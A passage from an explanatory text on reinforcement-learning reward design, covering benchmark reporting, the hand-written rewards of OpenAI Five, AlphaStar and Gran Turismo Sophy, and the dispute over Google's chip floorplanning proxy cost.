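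The correlation of 0.26 is weaker evidence than these examples, because most HumanoidBench clips got the lowest marks, leaving little variation to correlate, and the clips came from only two tasks. Judgments of naturalness are also less reliable than judgments of completion. On clips that both raters saw, their ratings correlated at 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips) and 0.83 for completion (24 clips). A larger group of outside raters might produce different figures, though probably few of them would say the rocking robot walks well.

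The comparison of search methods on HumanoidBench used average forward speed, as a fraction of 1 metre a second, as the score instead of the reference reward. A robot that rocks in place should score close to zero, but one that hops along facing backwards could still get the full score.

### Reading and reporting benchmark results

A published return is easiest to interpret by comparing it with what a trivial policy would get, which is 1,000 on Hopper, 5,000 on Humanoid and 0 on Half Cheetah. Dividing a Half Cheetah return by 1,000 gives roughly the average speed minus the average control cost.

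A researcher can save readers this work by reporting a few more things:

- the exact environment version, including the reward version if there are several, and the version of the simulator
- the task metric next to the return, such as distance travelled, and the share of episodes that end in a fall
- each reward term separately
- the return of a policy that does nothing
- baselines rerun in the same environment, not copied from earlier papers
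- video of typical episodes, and of the highest-scoring ones

Reporting the terms separately takes little effort, because Gymnasium returns them on every step. Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* gives the agent forward speed and control cost as two separate rewards, which add up to the standard reward when weighted by 1 and 0.1. Old logs are worth checking, because before version 5 the field for Ant's control cost sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

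Rerunning baselines takes the most computing time. McLean and colleagues needed about 6 hours per run on ten Meta-World tasks and 25 hours per run on all 50, using one high-end graphics processor. Ten runs each of three methods on all 50 tasks would take about a month on that machine.

These rewards are defensible despite their flaws, because a benchmark has to give every algorithm the same problem and a flawed reward can do that. If two algorithms train on Hopper's reward and one collects 3,500 while the other collects 2,500, the first was better at maximizing that function, however the hopping looks. The simulated hopper has no practical job to do, and the models, which date from around 2012, don't resemble real robots anyway. Changing a reward to improve it can do harm, as Meta-World's history shows, because new results can no longer be compared with earlier work.

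The defence covers only claims about how well an algorithm optimizes one version of one reward. RL² and MAML, for example, tie under one Meta-World reward and not under the other. The defence also weakens as algorithms improve. Farama Foundation considers even the most complex of the MuJoCo tasks solved by SAC and TD3, and once every algorithm gets close to the maximum, the remaining differences may have more to do with quirks of the reward than with learning. A claim that an algorithm is better at making robots walk needs a measure of walking instead of reward, such as distance, which can be calculated from the position Gymnasium already reports at every step.

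## Hand-written rewards in large game-playing projects

Competitive games have an exact task metric, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Designers usually add other terms to the reward to make learning easier, and they can test whether those terms helped by playing more games.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, needed no such terms. Its only reward came at the end of the game and was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which is called *self-play*. One copy wins whenever the other loses, so even two beginners produce games with different results, whereas an untrained robot arm with a success flag may get the same reward on every attempt. Before each move, AlphaZero also used the game's exact rules to search through continuations. It trained its network to choose the moves that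 the search rated best and to predict the result, so it learned from every position.

Other games are less suited to this approach. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) note in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a chess game usually lasts 80 moves and a Go game 150, while their agent took about 20,000 steps in a game of Dota 2. The agent chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions on an average step, compared with about 35 in chess, and saw only part of the map.

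### The reward for OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the *ancient*, a building in the other team's base. Heroes collect gold and experience, which make them stronger, and destroy the enemy's towers and barracks along the way.

OpenAI Five, the agent that Berner and colleagues trained by self-play, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting games that people abandoned. The team wrote its reward once, at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game, and changed it only slightly afterwards. These are the main terms:

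| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | The hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
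| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Last hit (finishing off a minor enemy unit) | −0.16 | The hero |
| Each second outside the assigned part of the map | −0.15 | The hero |

The penalties for kills and last hits correct for double counting, since both events also bring gold and experience, which the reward already counts. The gold and experience from a last hit are worth about 0.56, and the penalty lowers the total to about 0.4. Collision penalties and repair costs overlap in a similar way in driving.

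The penalty for losing health equals the reward for regaining it, so a hero gains nothing by getting hurt and healing repeatedly. The reward is curved so that health matters more when the hero has little left, with a penalty of 0.56 for losing the first half and 1.44 for losing the second. But a hero keeps the reward for gold that it later loses, and can be rewarded again for collecting more. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping but say that its guarantees don't apply, and the gold term alone would be enough to invalidate them.

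### How much winning counted

Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so most of the reward would come from the last part, and the agent would neglect the opening. To prevent this, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.22 after 30 and 0.10 after 45. For each hero, winning is worth the same as 833 gold at the start of the game, but about 8,300 gold after 45 minutes. The scaling therefore favours the original objective late in the game, although it also makes early gold more valuable than later gold.

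Discounting has the opposite effect on the opening. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor by its time horizon, defined as the length of a step divided by $1-\gamma$. A second training run from scratch, called Rerun, began with a horizon of three minutes. At that horizon, the reward for winning a 45-minute game counts for less than a millionth of its full value at the start, so the other terms determine what the agent learns about the opening. The original run eventually reached a horizon of 14 minutes, at which the win keeps about 4% of its value at the start of the same game. A skilled agent won more games when the team resumed its training with longer horizons, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes).

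### Opponents and teammates

The researchers subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. Suppose both teams collect gold without fighting and every hero gains 1,000. The subtraction cuts each hero's reward from 6 to 0, which removes an incentive for two copies of the same policy to learn to leave each other alone. This protects the objective because, as with winning, one team can gain only what the other loses. However, a team that is ahead can still earn reward by widening its lead instead of finishing the game.

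The heroes on a team also have to cooperate. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero's final reward is

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

The number $\tau$ (tau) is the *team spirit*. The table shows the effect when one hero collects 500 gold, worth 3 points.

| Team spirit | Reward for that hero | Reward for each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
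| 0.3 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The team's total is 3 in every row, so team spirit changes only how the reward is divided among the heroes. At a team spirit of 0.3, a hero that takes gold a teammate would otherwise have collected gains 2.1 points, although the team gains nothing. At 1, the hero's reward is the same whichever of them takes the gold.

The team started with low values of team spirit because these give each hero a clearer signal about its own actions. In small experiments, 0 was best at the beginning, but 0.5 soon became better. OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1. Rerun's had risen only to 0.8 when it reached OpenAI Five's skill level, and Rerun went on to win over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. The last increase to 1 may therefore matter little, although the two runs differed in other ways.

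Only the selfishness of the reward decreased. In Rerun, the team changed four settings during training but not the weights of the other reward terms, so the agent still earned reward for gold and towers at the end.

The penalty for leaving an assigned part of the map is the clearest case of rewarding a method. The agents had learned to move as a group of five, which earned more in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere. The team randomly assigned heroes to areas and penalized them for leaving. Before scaling and sharing, the penalty for 33 seconds in the wrong place was as large as the reward for winning. Agents the team later trained without the assignments did about as well, so the penalty was probably unnecessary.

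### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment, with a horizon of one hour, in which they trained an agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a random agent scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent reached 155. A hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254.

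The team had not expected the agent to learn so much from so little feedback. It was weak at the start of games but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, which fits the idea that the opening is hardest to learn from a result that comes much later. The agent also needed far more experience than one trained with the full reward. The experiment doesn't show how good it would have become with the main run's computing power.

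A discovery made while debugging suggests that the full reward limited OpenAI Five. A team member replaced 128 learned numbers in the network with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of games against the original while earning about the same reward under the table's terms. The team believes the main training run had missed this improvement because it could not favor one of two policies that earned equal reward, even if one won more.

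### AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, another long game with a partly hidden map. Its main reward was the result of the game. To keep it trying a range of strategies, its designers added *pseudo-rewards* for following choices from human games, such as the order of constructing buildings.

A pseudo-reward like this also rewards a method, and an agent trained only on it would copy a human opening and then lose. AlphaStar's version is milder than a fixed bonus for one good opening, because the human game to follow varied and the agent received a summary of it as an input. Berner and colleagues mention that their own system differed by using fixed rules to buy items instead of conditioning on human statistics. Fixed rules can't distort the reward, but they also prevent the agent from learning a better way to buy items.

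AlphaStar also learned in a league, where some agents were trained to beat particular others. These methods changed how the agent learned, as the evolved rewards did in Capture the Flag, but the designers still judged it by whether it won.

### When winning isn't the whole task

Gran Turismo Sophy, built by Sony AI, races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. It has to win and drive fairly. Human stewards decide which collisions deserve a penalty, and their rules are ambiguous.

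Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, first rewarded their agent, Sophy, for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. A constant step cost would state the aim of a fast lap more directly, but agents trained on it didn't learn to complete the track, according to a sentence from the submitted paper that a referee quotes in Nature's *Peer Review File*. The penalty for leaving the track also helped with speed. Without it, the average lap took 115.07 seconds instead of 114.47, and the share of laps within bounds fell from 98% to 90%.

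Rewarding progress alone didn't teach Sophy to win races. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, because it could collect plenty of progress reward without risking a crash. The team therefore added a reward proportional to the distance gained on each nearby car and an equal penalty for distance lost, so overtaking a car and then dropping back behind it earns almost nothing.

Fair driving was harder to express. The game detects contact between cars but not who was to blame. The team tried several formulas for assigning blame, but as the formulas became more accurate, stewards and test drivers judged the agents much too aggressive. For the final races, Sophy got a penalty for any collision, whoever caused it, and a larger one if the collision was probably unacceptable. This rule is stricter than racing etiquette, which allows some accidental contact, but it worked better than the more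 faithful versions. *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, an article about the project, explains that drivers become timid if the penalty is too high and dangerous if it is too low.

The same penalty could also make Sophy drive politely or recklessly, depending on its training opponents. After training only against the game's own, slower drivers, it was too aggressive, and after training against aggressive opponents it was no longer competitive. Training against copies of itself wasn't enough either, because people brake at slightly different moments, and an agent that doesn't expect this will hit them from behind. The team settled on a mixture of older agents and the game's drivers.

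### Between the July and October races

Sophy raced four top human drivers in July and October 2021. In July the human team had the better overall score, according to Kowatek's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo*, a reposted news article. In one July race, three Sophy cars held one another up and fell behind the leaders. A referee for Nature blamed the passing reward, saying it covered too short a time to teach Sophy to follow the car ahead and wait for a good place to overtake, as an experienced driver would.

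The explanation is plausible, though nobody tested it. A 2025 version of Sophy used a discount factor of 0.9896 and made ten decisions a second. If the July cars had similar settings, a pass 30 seconds away would have counted for only about 4% of its value.

Before October the team made small changes to the reward, along with changes to the networks and the training opponents. For its value estimates, it also began adding up seven steps of reward, instead of five, before relying on an estimate of the rest. In October, Sophy cars finished first and second in all three races and won by 104 points to 52. Because so much changed at once, it's unclear from the result how much the new reward contributed. Experiments on the October agent are better evidence. Removing parts of the collision penalty made the agent notably more aggressive, and removing the passing reward lowered its score against other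 Sophy cars.

Later versions kept the same kinds of terms. The next table compares the 2021 reward with the one Sony AI used as its baseline in 2025.

| Aim | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Progress along the track | Progress along the centre line |
| Staying on the track | Penalties for leaving it and for hitting walls | The same |
| Control of the car | Penalty for losing traction | Penalties for sudden steering and for frequent changes of direction |
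| Overtaking | Distance gained or lost on nearby cars | Position gained or lost on nearby cars |
| Fair driving | Penalty for any collision, and more if it was probably unacceptable | Penalty for any collision, and more if Sophy seems at fault, based on the square of the speed difference |

### Sophy against rewards written by a language model

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether a program could replace this hand-written reward. (The first author of the Eureka paper is a different Ma.) Their system starts with one line of text, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds:

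1. A language model writes ten rewards.
2. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient picks the five that best match earlier preferences.
3. The program trains an agent on each of the five.
4. A model that can read video compares the agents in pairs and chooses the best.
5. A person describes that agent's faults, and the language model uses the description to write new rewards.

The system has no numerical metric during the search. Each search trains 20 agents, each for a fifth as long as Sophy, which equals the training of four Sophy runs. A Sophy run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

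The researchers then trained agents with the final reward for as long as Sophy had trained and raced them against the game's built-in drivers. They set limits at the highest contact time and off-track time among five Sophy agents, and counted any agent that exceeded these limits as last. They ran each version of the system ten times.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
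| Within the limits on conduct | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average place than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full system matched Sophy's conduct in every run but beat its racing results in only three, so a single search is more likely than not to produce a weaker racer than Sophy. The hand-written reward still took far more expert time. Without human feedback, the number of valid agents dropped to three, which suggests that the person watching the cars mainly helped with conduct, although all the feedback came from one of the researchers.

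The video model's choices matched people's 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which people agreed with each other. Its advantage came mostly from numerical records of the race, since with video alone it matched people's choices only 63% of the time. The alignment filter in step 2 probably helped little, because it needed about 100 preferences to be reliable and each search collected at most 40.

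All 200 rewards the researchers examined included terms for progress, collisions and track limits, as Sophy's did. But 55% also included a reward for staying near the centre line, which had kept the earlier racing-game agents from their best trajectories. Only 15.5% included a bonus for crossing the finish line.

The generated rewards differed mainly in their weights. When the researchers adjusted the weights of two poor rewards, both matched the best reward almost perfectly on recorded drives. Retraining improved the agents' finishing places, but one agent then collided more than the match would suggest. Two rewards can therefore agree closely on recorded drives and still produce agents that behave differently.

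In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues used a smooth version of the alignment coefficient to learn rewards for Gran Turismo 7 directly from preferences. Agents trained on these rewards had more distinct driving styles than agents trained on rewards learned with the standard preference loss. The comparison is about style and is partly qualitative, so it doesn't settle whether a learned reward could replace Sophy's. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes the 2025 method among the 14 it reimplements, but it doesn't test on Gran Turismo, so it can't confirm the racing results.

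### Work without a scoreboard

OpenAI could detect errors in its reward because it could measure skill easily. A separate group of computers continually played each new version against a pool of 83 reference agents. Each version received a rating after 750 games, and a new version arrived about every two hours. The team could tell from these ratings that the lane penalty added little. The shaped reward alone would not have revealed that the network with the zeroed numbers had started winning more.

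Self-play also gave the agent stronger opponents as it improved, and a copy with a weakness lost games when the other copy could exploit it. A kitchen robot has no such opponent, and the flaws in the best driving policy for a bad reward can go unnoticed until somebody watches it crash. Berner and colleagues had huge computing power but still couldn't test every choice, so they set many details without full experiments.

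Some of these projects' techniques carry over to other tasks, such as giving equal and opposite rewards for gains and losses, and correcting for double counting. Subtracting an opponent's reward, however, only makes sense in a contest. Where a task has a plain reward, a small run on that reward alone is also worth doing, because it shows how much the shaping is needed.

Sophy is closer to most practical work. The team could measure lap times exactly, but it relied on stewards and test drivers to judge fair driving. It also used several stages of selection to choose which trained agents to race, instead of taking the last one. A referee considered this selection crucial to the result. Expert judgment is slow and expensive, and it covers only the behaviour the experts see.

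These projects are also well known because they succeeded. Their hand-written rewards worked while the teams could keep checking them against wins, lap times or stewards' decisions, so their success is weak evidence that similar rewards would work in projects without such a check.

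## Chip floorplanning: a fast proxy for a slow objective

Chip designers can measure the result they want, but the software can take three days to evaluate a single design. A reinforcement learning agent therefore has to train on a quick approximation. Since 2021, researchers have argued about how good one such approximation is and whether reinforcement learning is the best way to optimize it.

### Placing the macros

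Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit. A modern block may contain a few hundred *macros*, which are large ready-made parts such as memories, and millions of *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. *Macro placement*, also called floorplanning, means deciding where each macro goes on the block.

Commercial software then takes over. It places the standard cells around the macros, routes the wires and reports the results, a stage known as *place-and-route*. Designers look at four kinds of outcome:

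- Timing: whether signals arrive on time. *Worst negative slack* measures how late the latest signal is, and *total negative slack* adds up the lateness.
- Power consumption.
- Area.
- Routability: whether the wires fit in the space available.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained an agent at Google to place macros. They write that no single number measures the quality of a placement. They treat timing and wiring congestion as limits to meet, and power, area and wire length as quantities to minimize.

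The researchers say that commercial tools take up to 72 hours to evaluate one floorplan, and that reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations run one after another would take about 82 years. The researchers wanted a reward they could compute in a few milliseconds, which would bring the total to under a minute.

### The proxy cost

In their method, an episode is one attempt at placing a block:

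1. The program divides the block into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest.
2. At each step, the agent puts the next macro on a grid cell. The program rules out cells where the macro would make the area too dense.
3. After the last macro, a simple program places the standard cells in clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
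4. The program calculates the reward. Every earlier step has a reward of 0.

$$R = -(\text{wirelength} + \lambda \cdot \text{congestion} + \gamma \cdot \text{density})$$

The sum in brackets is the *proxy cost*, and lower is better. The program estimates a wire's length as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around all the points the wire must connect. To estimate congestion, it draws a simple route for every wire, works out what fraction of each grid cell's wiring capacity the routes use, and averages that fraction over the most crowded cells. Density is a similar measure of how tightly the parts are packed.

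This reward comes only once per episode, like a success flag, but two bad placements usually receive different rewards, so the agent can learn from it without shaping. The risk is that the formula omits timing and power, although Mirhoseini and colleagues included wirelength partly because it correlates with both.

The weights decide what the agent gives up. Here are two invented placements, with density weighted 0.5 throughout:

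| Placement | Wirelength | Congestion | Density | Cost with congestion weighted 0.5 | Cost with congestion weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

A scores better than B at a congestion weight of 0.1 and worse at 0.5. They tie at 0.2, where the penalty for A's extra 0.10 of congestion cancels its 0.02 advantage in wirelength. Which placement makes the better chip depends on whether A's wires still fit, and finding that out requires running place-and-route.

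Google has used weights on both sides of this tie. The 2021 paper sets the congestion and density weights to 0.01, but calls 0.1 a "sweet spot" for congestion in a test on one block. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the code Google released used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and that Google engineers advised the researchers to use 0.5 for both.

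### What the 2021 paper reported

In pre-training, the agent practised for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's TPU, a chip for machine learning. It then trained for up to six hours on each of five new blocks, and the researchers ran commercial software on the results.

The agent's placements had smaller worst negative slack than the human engineers' on all five blocks. The other measures were closer. The agent had lower power and shorter wires on three blocks, but more total negative slack on three. The paper's claim that the agent's layouts were comparable or superior to the engineers', which had taken months, is fair. RePlAce, an academic placement program, produced unusable results on three blocks.

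The paper also compared the agent with *simulated annealing*, a much older method. Annealing makes random changes to a starting placement, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and some that raise it, though fewer of these as the run goes on. Annealing ran for 18 hours and the agent for six, but annealing's placements still had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion, as measured by the proxy.

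### How the dispute unfolded

Google released the code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training. Around the same time, another group at Google wrote "Stronger Baselines", which claimed that a better version of simulated annealing beat the agent. Google declined to publish it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) write in *That Chip Has Sailed* that a company committee concluded the experiments didn't support the claims. They also say they gave the committee scripts that produced much better results for the agent than the draft had reported.

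Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, published their assessment in February 2023. Google had released two parts of the method, including the proxy cost, only as compiled programs, so the researchers reverse-engineered and reimplemented them. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the agent on four of six modern test cases and on all 17 older academic ones. Human experts also beat the agent on the final metrics for the large designs. Kahng had ties to both sides, having written the commentary that accompanied the 2021 paper in *Nature* and been the senior researcher behind RePlAce.

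*Nature* added an editor's note in September 2023 to tell readers it was investigating the paper. According to Goldie and colleagues, the investigation ended in April 2024, and an editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal published an addendum clarifying the methods and results, and removed the note. Google had released a pre-trained version of the agent a month earlier and renamed the system AlphaChip.

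In November 2024, Markov argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the 2021 paper had withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. His evidence came from the two earlier studies, "Stronger Baselines" and the 2023 assessment. He also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting. Goldie and colleagues deny both and say he offers no evidence. They also say he didn't disclose that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines" or that he worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing software.

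In their technical reply, they say the 2023 assessment didn't run their method as published. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the assessment with changes aimed at each objection. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| | 2021 paper | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released agent, and one the researchers pre-trained themselves |
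| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | Until progress stopped, up to 6 hours | 200 | 400, with new attempts after a failure |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The update still used half the graphics processors. The researchers defend this by citing a 2022 Google paper that recommended a setup with eight. They also point out that using fewer data-collecting programs makes training slower but not worse, and they trained for longer to compensate.

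The dispute mixes three questions that need different evidence: whether the proxy is a good guide to chip quality, how well the agent optimizes the proxy, and whether outsiders can reproduce the system. An agent could optimize a poor proxy very well, even in a system that outsiders can't reproduce.

### Whether the proxy predicts the outcome

To test the proxy, Cheng and colleagues ran full place-and-route on placements with low proxy cost that the agent had made for Ariane, an open-source processor. They then used Kendall's rank correlation again to compare the ranking by proxy cost with the ranking by each final metric.

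| Final metric | 2023: 15 placements at 45 nm | Update: 30 placements at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length after routing | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total negative slack | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Standard cell area | −0.01 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.40 means that the proxy orders about 70% of pairs correctly, and 0.09 means about 55%. The samples are small, and with 15 placements, chance alone often produces values up to about 0.38 in either direction, so the first column is inconclusive. With 30, the limit is about 0.25, so the proxy does seem somewhat related to wire length and power on this design. The table gives no evidence that it is related to timing.

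Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 test used one old technology and left out every placement with a cost above 0.9, which excluded most of the study's results. Leaving out bad placements does tend to lower a correlation, since a proxy can separate terrible placements from decent ones more easily than good from very good. But late in its search, an optimizer mostly works among good placements, so the proxy needs to be accurate there. Goldie and colleagues also say that the congestion and density weights probably need adjusting for older technologies, and that a separate study, AutoDMP, found that similar costs do correlate with final metrics. The update used a 7 nm design and got clearer results for wire length and power, but not for timing.

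Other results in the update are more favorable to the proxy. To measure how much results vary, the researchers trained the agent nine times on the 7 nm Ariane and ran place-and-route on each final placement. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, the placement with the lower proxy cost also had less total negative slack, a correlation of 0.72. For ten annealing runs on the same design, the correlation is 0.29. The researchers don't report these counts, which are calculated from their published results. Nine runs is a small sample, and two runs with almost identical proxy costs (0.964 and 0.965) had very different total negative slack (355 and 164 nanoseconds). Still, the nine runs suggest that the proxy may carry some information about timing that the test on 30 placements missed.

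The proxy does much worse at comparing placements from different methods. This table shows the update's results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, at 45 nm:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length after routing (m) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| Pre-trained agent | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
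| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

The human expert has the worst proxy cost but the best timing, and the reverse is true of annealing. This is one of the most extreme cases, but the pattern is common. The human placements had a higher proxy cost than the pre-trained agent's in every comparison, yet on the two large designs they were better on the final metrics in five of six cases.

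The weights account for part of the mismatch. On the 12 nm version of BlackParrot, annealing has a lower cost than Cadence's placer, 0.683 against 0.876, when both weights are 0.5. With the 2021 paper's weights of 0.01, the same components give 0.071 for annealing and 0.068 for Cadence, which reverses the ranking. After routing, Cadence's placement had 24% shorter wires and used 3% less power, but its total negative slack was about three times as large. The cost omits timing under either set of weights.

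Both sides therefore accept that the measured correlation is weak. Goldie and colleagues consider this normal and compare it to training language models to predict the next word. Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimizing this proxy isn't a sound strategy. It is still unclear how well the proxy works on Google's own chips, with weights suited to them. Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that a proxy must correlate positively with the true reward, but gave no rank correlation for the TPU blocks.

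Other researchers have tried to move the reward closer to the outcome. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design*, from 2021, describes a variant in which a router lays out the wires and the agent's reward is their exact total length. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that quality also depends on factors such as power delivery and the spacing around macros, and proposes learning the reward from experts' placements. A simpler approach is to train on the proxy and choose among the finished placements with the slow software. The correlation tests show that it is practical to run that software 30 times, though not 10,000 times.

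### Whether reinforcement learning optimizes the proxy better

This question has a cleaner test, because annealing and the agent can minimize exactly the same cost. In the update, annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases. The other three all went to a version of the agent, and all three were MemPool Group, the largest design, at 45, 12 and 7 nm. On the only TPU-era test case that Google has made public, its 7 nm version of Ariane, and on enlarged copies of it, the margins were small:

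| Design | Macros | Pre-trained agent | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ariane | 133 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| Two copies | 266 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Four copies | 532 | 0.707 | 0.693 |

The proxy is so loose that differences of 1% or 2% are weak evidence about the finished chip. The difference in computing cost is much larger. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, the agent needed 21,507 processor-hours, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, and annealing needed 896. That is about $2,100 against $36 at the cloud prices the researchers quote.

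Annealing had lost clearly in the 2021 paper, so the baseline must have changed. Cheng and colleagues let it make two more kinds of random change and started it from better placements. In the update, they also paused 80 copies of the search nine times during each run, each time replacing the other placements with the best eight. The result of the comparison depends on how much work went into each method, much as it does when a reward is tuned for only one of two algorithms.

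Goldie and colleagues objected mainly that the agent had been tested without pre-training, which they compare to testing a Go program that has never seen a game. They report that on Ariane, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. The update found a more limited benefit. On three versions of Ariane, the agent took about as long to reach a good placement with pre-training as without, but on the four-copy design it failed completely unless it was pre-trained. When the researchers pre-trained their own agent, it did worse than Google's, which suggests that Google's 20 varied blocks matter and that outsiders can't easily match them.

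Commercial placers don't minimize the proxy, so the only meaningful comparison with them is on final metrics. Cadence's placer had the shortest routed wires in eight of the update's nine cases. But Google reports that in a blind test of 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, engineers ranked its agent's placements above one leading commercial placer's by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and above another's by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google says its licences prevent it from publishing such comparisons in full, so outsiders can't check them.

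The evidence is fairly strong that, on public designs except MemPool Group, good annealing matches or beats the agent on the proxy with a small fraction of the compute. The update set out to test the 2021 method, so it left out a newer option in Google's code that uses a better program to place the standard cells. No one outside Google knows how the agent compares with current tools on Google's blocks.

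### Whether outsiders can reproduce the result

Outsiders can run the code, but that is different from repeating the published result. Cheng and colleagues trained the agent on Google's Ariane and got costs of 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's reference run. This is good evidence that they set it up correctly.

Researchers outside Google can't repeat the headline comparison because the five TPU blocks are confidential. Goldie and colleagues say that a separate team at Google replicated the paper's results before the code was released, which shows that the results didn't depend on one team's software. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by anyone else.

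Even with the same machine, design and random seed, the agent sometimes learned and sometimes failed, whereas annealing gave identical results every time. In the version of the code that the 2023 assessment used, an illegal placement earned a reward of −1. The agent's legal placement of MemPool Group at 45 nm had a cost of 1.253, which is a reward of −1.253, so by these figures an illegal placement would have scored better. The current version gives an illegal placement −4.

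The early suspicion that the method's results relied partly on an initial layout from commercial software has mostly gone away. The code uses this rough layout to group the standard cells, a step the 2021 paper didn't mention. In 2023, using it instead of a meaningless layout made the final wires 7% to 10% shorter. The update found no such benefit on a different version of Ariane, and Goldie and colleagues found none on a newer TPU block.

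Both sides have withheld data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the files behind the 2023 assessment's 45 nm results and didn't get them, and the 12 nm results are proprietary. The update came with public scripts and 7 nm test cases, and outside researchers have since replicated its annealing results.

Google's strongest evidence is that it uses the layouts. Goldie and colleagues count 10 in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, plus seven in a data-centre processor. Chip teams have little reason to accept bad layouts, so the method is probably useful to them. But this doesn't show that the learning algorithm is responsible for the layouts' quality. In the first production run, Google improved the agent's placements with simulated annealing, which shortened the wires by about 1%, and later replaced that step with a faster one. A direct test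 would compare the agent with other methods on the same blocks under the same conditions, but Goldie and colleagues know of no open test cases for the most advanced chip technologies.
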